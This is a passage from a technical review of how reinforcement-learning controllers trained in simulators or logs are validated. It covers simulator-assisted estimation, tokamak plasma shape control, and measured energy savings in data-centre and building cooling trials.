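If a simulator is informative but biased, real trials can correct it. The method of control variates estimates one policy's average real score from $n$ scenarios run both in reality and in simulation, and $k$ further scenarios run only in simulation. With $Y_i$ for the real scores, $G_i$ for their simulated counterparts and $G'_j$ for the additional simulated scores, the estimate is

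$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i - \beta G_i\big) + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta G'_j .$$

If the real trials happened to use easy scenarios, their simulated scores will also tend to be above the simulator's average, and the formula lowers the estimate accordingly. A constant bias in the simulator cancels out. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, show that with the best choice of $\beta$ the variance is

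$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\text{Var}(Y)}{n}\left(1 - \frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated scores across scenarios for this one policy. The table shows how many real trials alone would be as precise as 100 paired trials plus simulation.

| Correlation $\rho$ | With 900 extra simulated trials | With unlimited simulated trials |
|---|---|---|
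| 0.3 | 109 | 110 |
| 0.7 | 179 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 369 | 526 |

A high correlation across policies does not guarantee a high $\rho$. The simulator has a correlation of 0.92 across the five policies, but policy A succeeds in 90 per cent of simulated trials and 55 per cent of real ones. Even if every real success were paired with a simulated success, $\rho$ for policy A would be only 0.37, and unlimited simulation would save only about 14 per cent of the real trials.

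Luo and colleagues tested the method on 138 real driving events at intersections, a simulated reconstruction of each, and 781 more simulated events. The combined estimate of the closest distance to another vehicle was as precise as an estimate from 807 real events would have been. The conditions were good for the method because the simulator rebuilt the recorded scenes and the same driving policy had produced the recordings.

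On a four-legged robot tracking commanded speeds, $\rho$ was 0.07 over 200 paired tests, and 400 extra simulations reduced the variance by only 0.3 per cent. Learning a map from the command and the simulated error to the real error raised $\rho$ to 0.62, but the variance still fell by only about 6 per cent. Luo and colleagues equate this improvement to running 38 per cent more real tests, a figure that appears to exclude the tests used to fit the map. Judging by the variances they report, the improvement is equivalent to about 13 extra tests.

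Prediction-powered inference sets $\beta$ to 1, so the estimate is the simulated average plus the average difference between real and simulated scores. If policy A succeeds in 27 of 50 real trials and in 46 of the 50 matching simulated trials, and its overall simulated success rate is 0.90, the estimate is $0.90 + (27-46)/50 = 0.52$.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine this estimate with confidence intervals that remain valid for small samples. They took a robot arm trained to pick up a toy tomato and tested it on about 120 other objects. Using real and simulated results for 60 objects, each averaged over several starting positions, and simulations of 700 more, they reduced the average width of the 90 per cent interval from 0.187 to 0.16. Real trials alone would have needed over 25 per cent more objects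 to match this precision. The correlation was 0.72. For another policy, the method saved about 20 per cent of trials when the correlation was 0.59 and none when it was −0.05.

Adding simulations helps only up to a point, because the average difference between real and simulated scores is still estimated from 60 objects. The guarantee also assumes that the extra simulated objects come from the same population as the real ones. The team took the extra objects from an online library and kept those similar to the real ones, so this assumption held only approximately.

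Badithela and colleagues warn that the intervals used with control variates can be too narrow, because they rely on a variance estimated from few pairs. In a test that used one simulator in place of the real system, adding simulations sometimes made these intervals miss the true value more often. If the real and simulated scenarios can't be matched, *X4Val* (2026) offers a version of the method that learns to predict real scores from unpaired data.

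### New policies, new sites and selected policies

A correlation between simulated and real performance is specific to the policies, tasks and site used to measure it. It may not hold for a new policy, especially one that relies more on something the simulator renders badly. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that video simulators tuned on familiar policies may misrank new ones. The safest check is to tune the simulator on some policies and measure the correlation on others.

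Moving to a new site changes the lighting, the floor and the equipment. Scan quality also matters. When Kadian and colleagues deleted 5 per cent of the surface triangles in their scanned room, the correlation between simulated and real performance fell by 23 per cent. A team that rebuilds the simulator for each site therefore needs at least a few real trials at each.

Choosing a policy by its score in the simulator it was trained in is the most serious problem, because selection inflates scores just as training does. Suppose 100 versions of a policy are equally good on the plant, but quirks of the simulator give their simulated scores a standard deviation of 5 points. The version with the highest simulated score will look about 12 points better than it is. Correlations from policies trained on real data, like SIMPLER's, don't show how well a simulator predicts the real performance of policies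 optimized in it for millions of steps. The chosen policy needs real trials that weren't used to choose it. Where one failure could be disastrous, a good average over those trials is still not enough.

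## Plasma control on tokamaks

A tokamak holds a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have broken up into ions and electrons, inside a ring-shaped vessel. One set of coils produces a magnetic field along the ring, and an electric current through the plasma adds a field that winds around it. A second set, the poloidal field coils, pushes and squeezes the plasma. Magnetic shape control means adjusting the currents in these coils to keep the plasma in the desired position and cross-section. Tall cross-sections hold heat better, but the field that stretches the plasma also makes it vertically unstable, so a small displacement grows exponentially unless the coils correct it. If the controller loses control of the plasma, the plasma hits the wall and its current collapses. This sudden loss, called a disruption, produces forces that can damage the vessel.

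A tokamak plasma is either limited, with its edge touching the wall, or diverted. The edge of a diverted plasma stays clear of the wall and has a corner called an X-point, where the poloidal field is zero. Heat that escapes near the X-point flows to the divertor, a part of the wall built to withstand it.

Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, describe the conventional way to control a tokamak plasma. Engineers calculate a programme of coil currents in advance, then add separate PID loops for the plasma's vertical position, radial position and current. An outer loop corrects the shape. No sensor measures the plasma boundary directly, so this loop needs software that reconstructs it from magnetic measurements in real time. Such controllers usually work well, but each new shape takes a lot of design work. Degrave's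 team, from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center, replaced the whole arrangement with one neural network on TCV, the centre's research tokamak.

### Simulating a plasma with a free boundary

The policies in this field mostly train in free-boundary equilibrium simulators, which calculate where the plasma's edge lies instead of taking it as given. These treat the coils and the metal of the vessel as electric circuits. Let $I$ be their currents, $M$ the inductances that couple them, $R$ their resistances, $V$ the applied voltages and $\Psi_p$ the magnetic flux that the plasma sends through them. Then

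$$M\frac{dI}{dt} + \frac{d\Psi_p}{dt} + RI = V.$$

The plasma is so light that the simulator can neglect its inertia and assume that the magnetic force balances the pressure gradient at every instant, $\mathbf{J}\times\mathbf{B} = \nabla p$, where $\mathbf{J}$ is the current density, $\mathbf{B}$ the magnetic field and $p$ the pressure. For an axisymmetric plasma, this becomes the Grad–Shafranov equation. At every time step, the simulator solves this equation for the currents and plasma shape.

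Neither equation determines how pressure and current are distributed inside the plasma. That depends on how heat and particles leak outwards, which is much harder to predict. FGE, the simulator for TCV, leaves this transport out and describes the interior with a few adjustable numbers. It is still slow. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) report in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* that each step during training takes about two seconds on one processor core. Simulating one second of plasma requires 10,000 steps and therefore takes more than five hours.

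### The TCV experiments of 2022

Each simulated run began at the moment when the policy would take over, with a plasma state reconstructed from an earlier TCV experiment. The policy received 92 magnetic and electrical measurements and the targets for that time step, and set the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second.

At the start of each run, the simulator randomly drew the plasma's electrical resistance, its normalised pressure and the concentration of its current near the centre from ranges based on experimental data. The policy never received these values, because TCV cannot measure them directly. The team also fitted the sensors' delay and noise and the power supplies' delay and bias to data from the machine. They added a random voltage offset that changed from run to run.

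Degrave and colleagues trained the policy to avoid regions where they knew FGE was inaccurate, rather than improving the physics there. They call this method learned-region avoidance. A run ended with a large penalty if it entered a forbidden region or exceeded an operating limit, such as the maximum coil current. Milder penalties discouraged other states. For example, TCV's power supplies can stick at zero output when a coil's current changes direction and the requested voltage is too low. The team penalized currents near zero, and the policy learned to raise the voltage whenever a current had to cross zero. The method doesn't require a model of the fault, but the designers have to know about the fault beforehand.

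Training used 5,000 copies of the simulator and usually took one to three days. The policy had to produce each command within 50 microseconds, so it was a small network without memory. The critic did have a memory, and critics without one did worse, even with almost five times as many parameters.

On TCV, the conventional controller formed each plasma, and a learned policy took over at a preset time. The policies received no further training. The table gives their root-mean-square errors.

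| Plasma | Error in plasma current | Error in shape |
|---|---|---|
| Series of basic changes in current, height and shape | 0.62 kA | 0.75 cm |
| Very tall plasma (elongation 1.9) | 1.2 kA | 1.6 cm |
| Shape proposed for the ITER tokamak, with extra heating | 2.6 kA | 1.4 cm |
| Negative triangularity (a reversed D) | 3.5 kA | 1.3 cm |
| Snowflake (two X-points close together) | 0.50 kA | 0.65 cm |

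The team considered 5 kA and 2 cm reasonable targets, and every policy met them. The shape reconstruction is accurate only to about 1 cm, so differences between the smallest shape errors are not meaningful.

The tall plasma was the hardest to stabilise. Its calculated growth rate exceeded 1,400 per second, so an uncorrected displacement nearly tripled every 0.7 milliseconds, or seven control steps. In the simple delayed loop discussed earlier, no gain stabilises the system if the delay exceeds the inverse of the growth rate, here 0.7 milliseconds. A policy trained in a simulator without the measured delays could easily have failed. In another experiment, a policy held two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds. Degrave and colleagues think conventional methods could probably do this too, though with much more design effort.

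Zero-shot transfer worked for a wide range of shapes, using a simulator that omits heat transport. However, some quantities settled at a constant offset from their targets. The policies are also not guaranteed to avoid disruptions, so Degrave and colleagues recommend a simpler fallback controller or an interlock on machines that cannot tolerate disruptions. They report no matched runs with TCV's conventional controller, so their results are good evidence that one method can handle many shapes, but not that it tracks any of them more accurately than the conventional controller.

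### What still needed mending

Tracey and colleagues worked on the slow training, the constant offsets and the remaining inaccuracy. To speed up training, they divided a long experiment into three parts and started some of the simulators at the beginning of each part, so that training included the difficult later phases from the outset. This cut the time needed to reach a reward of 96 out of 100 from 40 hours to about 10, and a policy trained this way ran on TCV without visible jumps where the parts met.

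To reduce the offsets, they gave the policy an extra input, the average error in plasma current since the start of control. In simulation, this greatly reduced the offset in current but slightly increased shape errors. The average is a weaker remedy than the integral term in a PID controller, because under a constant error the average stays constant while the integral grows.

To improve accuracy, the team changed the reward so that even small errors reduced it. They compared the resulting policies in simulation and on TCV, with one real shot per policy.

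| Task | Policy | Error in simulation | Error on TCV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a simple shape | Earlier work | 0.688 cm | 1.209 cm |
| Hold a simple shape | Updated training software | 0.350 cm | 0.698 cm |
| Hold a simple shape | Updated, with stricter reward | 0.178 cm | 0.863 cm |
| Place the snowflake's X-points | Earlier work | 3.46 cm | 3.66 cm |
| Place the snowflake's X-points | Stricter reward | 0.27 cm | 1.74 cm |

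On the simple shape, the stricter reward halved the error in simulation but increased it by 24 per cent on the real machine. Choosing by simulated score would have selected the wrong policy, as with OpenAI's robot hand. Tracey and colleagues suggest that the plasma's resistance was near the edge of the training range during that shot, and that the stricter policy tolerated this less well. The error started small and grew over the one second of control, which fits their explanation, but one shot is not enough to confirm it.

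The snowflake result was better, with the X-point error on TCV falling 52 per cent according to the table's figures (the paper's text gives 59.7). But the plasma began to oscillate vertically and disrupted 0.58 seconds after the policy took over, and the error figure covers only the time before the policy lost control. The paper's abstract mentions a 65 per cent improvement in shape accuracy, but that figure comes only from simulation.

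The team also tested in simulation how well a trained policy handled changes to its original task. Raising the target current from 150 to 160 kA lowered the reward only from 98.5 to 94.7. Moving the target shape down by 2 cm was also harmless, but moving it by 20 cm cut the reward to 33.5 because the policy failed to form a diverted plasma.

### Hot and cold plasmas on DIII-D

Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) applied learned shape control to DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego. Their simulator, NSFsim, adds a one-dimensional model of heat and particle transport to the free-boundary equations. The policy replaced the real-time reconstruction and the conventional shape loop, and sent commands to the power electronics of 18 coils 4,000 times a second.

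Pressure matters for shape because a hotter plasma pushes outwards and needs a stronger field to hold it in place. The team tried two ways of preparing a policy for this:

- **RL24:** Each simulated run started with random temperatures. The simulator then calculated transport without any external heating, so the plasma cooled during the run.
- **RL25:** Each run used measured temperature and density profiles, multiplied by a random factor of up to 4. The profiles then stayed constant for the whole run.

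An RL24 policy therefore trained mostly on falling pressure, and an RL25 policy on steady pressure at many different levels.

The first RL24 policy controlled a strongly heated plasma for three seconds, although its training runs had lasted at most one second. It kept the plasma's centre on target, even after the operators switched off the separate fast loop for vertical stability. But the plasma's outer boundary moved much closer to the wall. Subbotin and colleagues attribute this to the higher pressure and the policy's coil currents, which were 15 per cent lower in total and so let the plasma expand. A second RL24 policy, trained on a weakly heated plasma, also drifted under strong heating and recovered once the heating stopped.

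The RL25 policies kept the shape within 1.5 cm and the centre within 1 cm, and changes in heating had no visible effect on them. The X-point's vertical error was larger, at about 4 cm, probably because training had not varied the distribution of current near the plasma's edge. Its horizontal error was about 0.4 cm. The X-point figures come from the last 100 milliseconds of control in 11 shots, so they exclude the transition after each takeover.

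The improvement from RL24 to RL25 is plausible evidence that training on steady pressure helps, but the two sets also differed in their reference shots, sensors and amount of starting data. Each policy is also limited to one wiring of DIII-D's coils, which operators change through a patch panel when they want a different kind of plasma shape.

### Training for missing sensors

Magnetic sensors fail between shots and sometimes during them. In *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues, 2026), much of the same team trained one policy to cope with such failures and follow changing target shapes. In every simulated run, each of 114 sensors had a 30 per cent chance of being missing for the whole run. The target switched every quarter of a second among 120 shapes from past DIII-D experiments.

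In simulations without the 33 sensors that were out of use on DIII-D, the policy's average shape error was 4.1 cm, compared with 3.4 cm for a policy trained for exactly those failures. Training with only 10 per cent of sensors missing gave an error of 5.4 cm, and policies trained with 50 per cent or more missing lost the diverted shape on some targets.

The team then used the 30 per cent policy on two real discharges. In the first, number 205576, the results for the overall shape differed sharply from those for the X-point.

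| Where | Controller | Shape error | X-point error |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFsim, the training simulator | Learned | 4.02 cm | 1.03 cm |
| GSevolve, an independent simulator | Learned | 4.50 cm | 2.76 cm |
| GSevolve | Conventional | 1.87 cm | 1.04 cm |
| DIII-D | Learned | 3.41 cm | 6.91 cm |

The shape error is averaged over eight boundary points, only one of which is the X-point. It was smaller on the real machine than in either simulator, so judging transfer by it alone would have hidden the X-point problem. In the two phases of the other discharge, the X-point errors were 2.80 and 4.15 cm on the real machine, compared with 2.50 and 2.63 cm in GSevolve.

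Sorokin and colleagues suggest that DIII-D's raw magnetic readings contain a constant offset. The reconstruction software has been calibrated to compensate for it, but a policy that uses the raw readings doesn't get that correction. They did not test this. An easy first test would be to add an offset to the simulated sensors and check whether the same X-point error appears.

The conventional controller had the smaller shape error in all three GSevolve comparisons. Engineers had tuned it for this operating point, and the learned policy's main advantage is supposed to be its tolerance of missing sensors. The comparisons did not measure how much the conventional controller degrades when sensors fail.

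### Holding the plasma's height on EXL-50U

Xing and colleagues gave their policy a narrower task on the spherical tokamak EXL-50U, controlling only the plasma's height. Height control was worth improving because vertical displacement accounted for 77 per cent of the disruptions in an earlier series, in which 95 of 251 discharges disrupted. The existing PID controller typically holds limited plasmas to within millimetres, but diverted ones often keep oscillating by about 5 cm. The 38 per cent disruption rate is specific to that experimental campaign and is not a limit of conventional control. A survey of the European tokamak JET, cited by Xing and colleagues, found that better operating scenarios had cut its disruption rate from about 15 per cent to below 4 per cent.

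The simulated test mentioned earlier used a shot held out from design and training. Each controller had to raise the plasma by 50 millimetres, hold it there and bring it back. The tracking error in the table gives more weight to errors that persist late in the run.

| Controller | Time to settle within 5 mm | Time-weighted tracking error ($10^{-5}$ m·s²) | Typical coil voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
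| PID | 77 ms | 6.67 | 35.7 V |
| LQR | Never | 96.07 | 37.7 V |
| Learned | 10 ms | 14.14 | 24.4 V |
| LQR with integral term | 79 ms | 9.20 | 36.8 V |
| Learned with integral term | 19 ms | 3.06 | 30.3 V |

PID already contains an integral term, so the fair comparison is with the learned policy that also has one. That policy had less than half of PID's tracking error and used less voltage. The learned policy without an integral term tracked worse than PID, so much of the advantage in accuracy came from the integral term, a classical remedy for model error.

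In each of seven shots on the real machine, the team compared PID control over the 100 milliseconds before the takeover with the learned policy over the 100 milliseconds after it. The average error was typically 1 to 5 millimetres for both, and the policy used less voltage in every shot. Comparing them within the same shot removes many differences between plasmas, but the policy always came second and took over a plasma that PID had already steadied. Xing and colleagues label the deployed policy as the version without the integral term, so these shots do not show whether the integral term helps on the machine.

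LQR also worked on EXL-50U, controlling the plasma's height for 600 milliseconds in another shot, with a standard deviation of about 6 millimetres. In simulation, LQR had shown a large offset when the target moved away from the centre, but in this shot the target stayed at zero.

### Short takeovers and routine operation

All these policies took over a plasma that a conventional controller had already formed, and kept it for a short time.

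| Machine | What the policy controlled | Longest window described |
|---|---|---|
| TCV | Current, position and shape | About 1 s |
| DIII-D | Position and shape | 3 s |
| EXL-50U | Height | 0.2 s |

The other EXL-50U policy, which regulated plasma current and radial position, ran for up to 0.65 seconds. On DIII-D, the team worked at the end of shots to avoid disturbing other people's experiments.

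Longer tests expose a controller to new conditions. In one of the seven EXL-50U shots, the policy stayed in control for another 100 milliseconds while the plasma current ramped down. The plasma drifted from its target and its oscillations grew. Xing and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the changing plasma and the model. The slow drift on shot 10311, after a different learned controller took over, would also have been easy to miss in a very short test.

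The number of shots is also small. Xing and colleagues report stable control in more than ten takeovers, but ten successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of 26 per cent per takeover. None of these groups reports a learned controller's disruption rate over a whole campaign, which an operator would need to know before replacing the conventional controller.

Routine operation also includes building the plasma up and shutting it down. In *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for the build-up on EAST, a tokamak in China, but have run it only in simulation, as a tool for planning experiments. A conventional loop still handled vertical stability. Across 1,024 combinations of targets, the policy formed a diverted plasma in 86 per cent of runs and still had one at the end of the 1.2-second run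 in 58 per cent. For the highest third of target currents, 28 per cent of runs ended with a diverted plasma. Adishchev and colleagues believe that many of the failed targets are physically unreachable without extra heating.

Subbotin and colleagues propose that a power plant run in a narrow range of conditions and that its policy be trained on exactly that range. Anything outside the range would count as a fault and trigger the machine's protection. However, some of the conditions varied in training, such as the plasma's resistance on TCV, cannot be measured directly. The protection system would have to estimate them during the shot, and an error in that estimate could leave the policy controlling a plasma it had never trained on.

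## Cooling data centres and commercial buildings

A cooling plant's controller has far more time to act than a tokamak's. The policies on TCV issued commands 10,000 times a second, whereas Google's data-centre controller acts every five minutes. If it performs badly, the plant's old rules can take over. Determining whether the learned controller saves energy is harder, because electricity use depends heavily on the weather and conditions change from day to day.

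### How a chilled-water plant works

Large buildings often remove heat through two loops of water. Chilled water in the first loop absorbs heat from the indoor air and carries it to the chillers, which are large refrigeration machines. The chillers transfer the heat to condenser water in the second loop, and cooling towers release it outdoors, mainly by evaporation. In cold weather, some plants can cool the building with the chillers' compressors off, which is called free cooling.

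*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the control of two such plants. Every five minutes, the controller read 50 measurements, such as temperatures and flow rates, chosen from 176 available. It set 12 values, including the temperature of the water leaving each chiller, the flow of condenser water, and the number of chillers, towers and pumps in use. Many of these are setpoints, targets that existing local control loops track. A program of hand-written rules, called the sequence of operations, normally chooses them.

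Running the tower fans harder uses more electricity, but it cools the condenser water, so the chillers use less. The best balance depends on the weather, the load and the number of machines running. The controller also had to satisfy 59 constraints on the commands and 24 on the measurements. For example, the chillers could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so before turning one off, the controller had to ensure that the others could carry the load for that long.

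A day of operation yields only about 300 readings, nearly all from similar weather. Over months, scale and dirt make the chillers less efficient until someone cleans them, and temperature sensors drift until someone recalibrates them. A simulator fitted in spring may therefore be wrong by autumn. A trial has to last long enough to cover different weather, and the plant may change during that time.

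### Google's controllers

*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) makes the best-known claim in this field. Their team trained neural networks on a data centre's logs to predict its power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is its total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour so that the system could avoid settings that would violate operating limits. The system recommended settings, and human operators applied them.

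The published evidence is a graph of one "typical day", on which PUE fell when the team turned the recommendations on and rose when they turned them off. Switching within a day removes much of the effect of the weather, but a single chosen day is weak evidence of the average saving. The 40 per cent saving applies only to cooling energy. Evans and Gao equate it to a 15 per cent cut in the PUE overhead, the part above 1. In a building with a PUE of 1.2, that would lower PUE by 0.03 and total electricity use by 2.5 per cent.

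*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes a controller for cooling the server floor, where dozens of air handlers each have a fan and a chilled-water valve. The team varied every fan speed and valve position at random within a safe range for three hours. They fitted a linear model to these data to predict the next 30 seconds from the previous two and a half minutes, and a model-predictive controller used it to set all the fans and valves together.

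A model fitted to a week of ordinary logs, 56 times as much data, produced a controller with a higher average cost, 117.9 compared with 110.2. The old PID loops had held the outgoing air at a fixed offset from the incoming water, so the logs contained little information about the effect of the valves. Each controller ran for only about a day. Lazic and colleagues estimate a potential saving of about 9 per cent of the floor's cooling costs compared with a week of PID control.

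Google then let a learned system control cooling plants directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) lists eight safety mechanisms. The system rejects commands when it has low confidence in its predictions, and both the cloud software and the local control system check each command against safety limits. Operators can return to the previous control rules at any time. Google also restricted the system to a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings.

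Over nine months, the reported improvement in electricity use per unit of cooling, compared with the plant's historical performance, grew from 12 to about 30 per cent. This measure accounts for changes in the cooling load but not in the outdoor temperature, which matters because the system learned to exploit winter conditions. Gamble and Gao attribute the growth to more training data. They report no comparison with the old rules over the same months, which could have separated the effect of learning from the effects of weather and other changes.

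### The trial in two commercial buildings

Luo's team, from DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane, ran a much better designed trial. At each site, the learned controller and the sequence of operations ran on alternate days for three months. Since a week has an odd number of days, each ran equally often on every day of the week. The team discarded data from the two hours after each handover, when the previous controller still affected the building. They compared the two controllers over hours with similar outdoor temperatures and loads, then averaged the differences, weighted by the time spent in each condition.

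The learned controller used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the first site as a university campus and the second as a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Engineers had tuned the baseline rules before the trials, so the savings might be larger compared with an average plant. But the trials took place between the hot and cold seasons, and the savings were smaller when temperature and load were high, so a plant that runs near full capacity all summer would probably save less.

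Luo and colleagues first had to fix a serious fault: their network predicted energy use without using the commands as a guide. The old rules had issued nearly the same commands all the time, so the network's average error was low anyway. The team wrote a few dozen tests of cause and effect and chose models by these tests instead of by prediction error. One test checked whether the predicted energy use changed correctly when a plant with a low load went from two chillers to one. They also trained only on data from the learned controller's own varied commands, although the rules had produced about ten times as much data.

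Some of the constraints also conflicted, leaving no permitted command, and the plant then went back to its old rules. Other constraints ruled out settings that the old rules used routinely. The team gave up on learning how many chillers to run and wrote a rule for it by hand.

The controller also learned to compensate for a badly calibrated sensor. One chiller's thermometer read 2 °F higher than the one on the main supply pipe, so the controller set the chiller to 47 °F to get 45 °F water. This saves energy until someone recalibrates the chiller's thermometer, after which the same setting would produce 47 °F water, 2 °F above the limit.

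All four of these Google projects learned from logs, deliberate experiments or both, and none trained a policy in a physics simulator. The survey counts the commercial buildings as reinforcement learning but not Google's data centres, because no public primary source confirms that the data centres used it. But even the controller in the commercial buildings resembles predictive control, because it predicted energy use over the next 15 minutes for up to 100,000 possible commands and usually picked the best one that met the constraints.

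### Meta's simulator

Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a policy, trained in a simulator, that sets how much air the supply fans deliver to halls cooled with outside air. During training, the simulator runs different airflows from recorded conditions, and the policy network learns to copy the best ones.

The simulator solves heat-balance equations for the building and includes a copy of its control rules. Meta (2022) tested it on a severe winter storm in Texas. It predicted 15 days of supply-air temperature from the weather, the server load and two setpoints, with an average error of 0.5 °F (0.3 °C). Nobody had fitted the model to sensor data for this test. On 24 random dates in 2021, the error was 1.3 °F. However, the control system holds the supply air near its setpoint, so even a model with sizeable errors could predict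 this temperature well. The policy saves energy by reducing airflow, so a more relevant test would measure how accurately the simulator predicts temperatures around the servers when airflow is low.

In a pilot that began in 2021, the policy cut supply-fan energy by 20 per cent and water use by 4 per cent on average. Fan power rises roughly with the cube of speed, so a 20 per cent saving needs only about 7 per cent less airflow. Meta plots the policy's airflow against the old system's setpoint over one week, but gives little detail on how it calculated the averages. A full account would also include the energy used by the servers' own fans, which may speed up if the servers get too little air.

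Meta's *Closed Loop Cooling Explained* (2026) reports that the company has since extended the method to its air-cooled data centres, but the savings it gives are from the pilot. Most of Meta's newest AI halls use liquid cooling, so a result about supply fans doesn't apply to them. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning Implementations for Sustainable Operation* studies learned control of liquid cooling, using a simulation of the cooling system of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

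### Learning from logs on a live data centre

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy without a simulator, using offline reinforcement learning on a fixed set of logs. The main danger of this method is that the critic overestimates the value of commands missing from the logs, so training penalises the policy for departing far from recorded commands. The team also built the room's layout into the network and required the network's predictions to be consistent forwards and backwards in time.

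The policy controlled fans and valves in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China for more than 2,000 hours in total. The operator first allowed it to control 4 of the 11 cooling units in a room, then 6, then all 11. The team reports that the ratio of energy used by the cooling units to energy used by the servers fell by 14 to 21 per cent, with no temperature violations.

That measure leaves out the chillers and pumps. The policy ran the fans slower and opened the water valves slightly more, which shifts some of the work to them. In the first room, the cooling units drew about 5 kilowatts less when the policy controlled all of them. If the chillers and pumps used 100 kilowatts, a 5 per cent increase would cancel that saving.

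The largest savings, 20 and 21 per cent, also come from short runs between 30 October and 12 November, which the team compared with two PID days in May. The policy saved 14 to 18 per cent on days in the same week of May as the PID runs, which is a fairer comparison. In another test, the policy ran for 14 days and PID for the next 14, and the policy used less energy at every server load.

### Live trials compared

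*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods for a month each in an occupied Indiana house with a heat pump. The learned controller first imitated historical data and then adapted in the house. It saved 20.9 per cent of the heating energy compared with a constant setpoint, but even with a month of data, the 95 per cent interval was wide, from 2.6 to 38.3 per cent.

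| Trial | Source of the controller | Comparison | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2016 | Plant logs | On and off within one typical day | Up to 40% of cooling energy |
| Google server floor, 2018 | Three hours of experiments | A week of PID | About 9% of floor cooling cost |
| Google, autonomous, 2018 | Plant data | Historical efficiency | 12%, rising to about 30% |
| Two commercial buildings, 2022 | Plant data | Tuned rules on alternate days | 9% and 13% of plant energy |
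| Meta pilot, from 2021 | Physics simulator | Existing control system | 20% of supply-fan energy |
| Chinese data centre, 2024 | Plant logs | PID on other days | 14–21% of cooling-unit energy per unit of server energy |
| House in Indiana | Logs, then adaptation | Constant setpoint | 20.9% of heat-pump energy |

The percentages refer to different parts of the energy bill, so ranking them does not show which method is best. The commercial-building figures are the most convincing because the comparison alternated between controllers over time and covered the whole chiller plant.

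### Building simulators and test suites

EnergyPlus, a widely used simulator from the US Department of Energy, calculates a building's heat flows and energy use from its construction, equipment, weather and schedules. Sinergym connects EnergyPlus to standard reinforcement-learning software. BOPTEST supplies ready-made simulated buildings with baseline controllers and common scores, so that teams can compare results. Google's smart-building suite combines recordings from real buildings with a simpler simulator that users can calibrate to those recordings.

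To calibrate such a model, an engineer adjusts uncertain inputs, such as air leakage and heat from occupants, until its output matches the meters. ASHRAE Guideline 14, an American standard for measuring savings, uses two errors. With $E_k$ for metered energy in period $k$, $\hat E_k$ for the prediction and $\bar E$ for average metered use, they are, in simplified form,

$$\text{CV(RMSE)} = \frac{1}{\bar E}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k (E_k - \hat E_k)^2}, \qquad \text{NMBE} = \frac{\sum_k (E_k - \hat E_k)}{n\,\bar E}.$$

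The first measures the typical error and the second measures the average bias. Neither tests how the building responds to new commands, and a simulator with wrong inputs can still match an energy bill if the errors cancel out.

A simulator learned from logs can also get the response to commands wrong. Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, built one for a hotel that made predictions by looking up similar past situations. In the logs, valves were open when rooms were hot, because the old controller had opened them. For some rooms the simulator reproduced this correlation instead of the cooling effect, and for most rooms the simulated valve had no effect. The team dropped the simulator and now trains the policy on recorded data every night. The policy has run on 104 units only in shadow mode, where the system logs its commands but doesn't carry them out, so there are no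 measured savings yet.

Simulated savings are often larger than the 9 and 13 per cent measured in the commercial buildings. *Reinforcement Learning Testbed for Power-Consumption Optimization* (Moriyama, De Magistris and colleagues, 2018) reports a 22 per cent improvement over a controller built into EnergyPlus. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (Musgrave, Bhattacharjee and Saha, 2025) claims up to 28 per cent over reactive rules, using chiller and demand models built from historical data. The buildings and baselines differ, so these figures don't show how much simulators overstate savings. Working that out would require simulated and measured savings for the same controller in the same building, which neither the Google papers nor Meta's posts provide.

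Some simulator-trained controllers have saved energy in real buildings. Mulayim's team cites a 30-day trial in a Swiss residential test building, where a policy trained in a neural-network simulator cut energy use by 26 to 32 per cent from a measured baseline. But that trial accounts for most of the 43 days of earlier residential field tests the team found. For data centres, the review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) also finds that evidence from deployments has not kept up with algorithm development, and that researchers rarely connect prediction accuracy to actual savings.

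### Working out a saving

A building can't run two controllers at once, so every saving depends on an estimate of what the old one would have used. Suppose that the old controller's daily energy use, in kilowatt-hours, followed

$$\hat E = 2000 + 200\,\max(T - 18,\,0),$$

where $T$ is the day's mean outdoor temperature in °C. This is a change-point model, because use starts to rise at a balance temperature, here 18 °C. In July, with every day at 28 °C, the building used 4,000 kWh a day. The learned controller took over in September, with every day at 23 °C, and used 2,700. Occupancy was also lower in September, which would have saved the old controller 100 kWh a day. Finally, suppose that an engineer could have cut the old controller's use by 4 per cent by retuning its rules.

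| Baseline | Expected use (kWh a day) | Apparent saving |
|---|---|---|
| July meter readings | 4,000 | 32.5% |
| Adjusted for temperature | 3,000 | 10.0% |
| Adjusted for temperature and occupancy | 2,900 | 6.9% |
| Retuned rules, adjusted for both | 2,784 | 3.0% |

The learned controller used the same energy in every row. The third row gives its estimated saving over the old controller, and the last row gives the estimated saving beyond what competent tuning would achieve.

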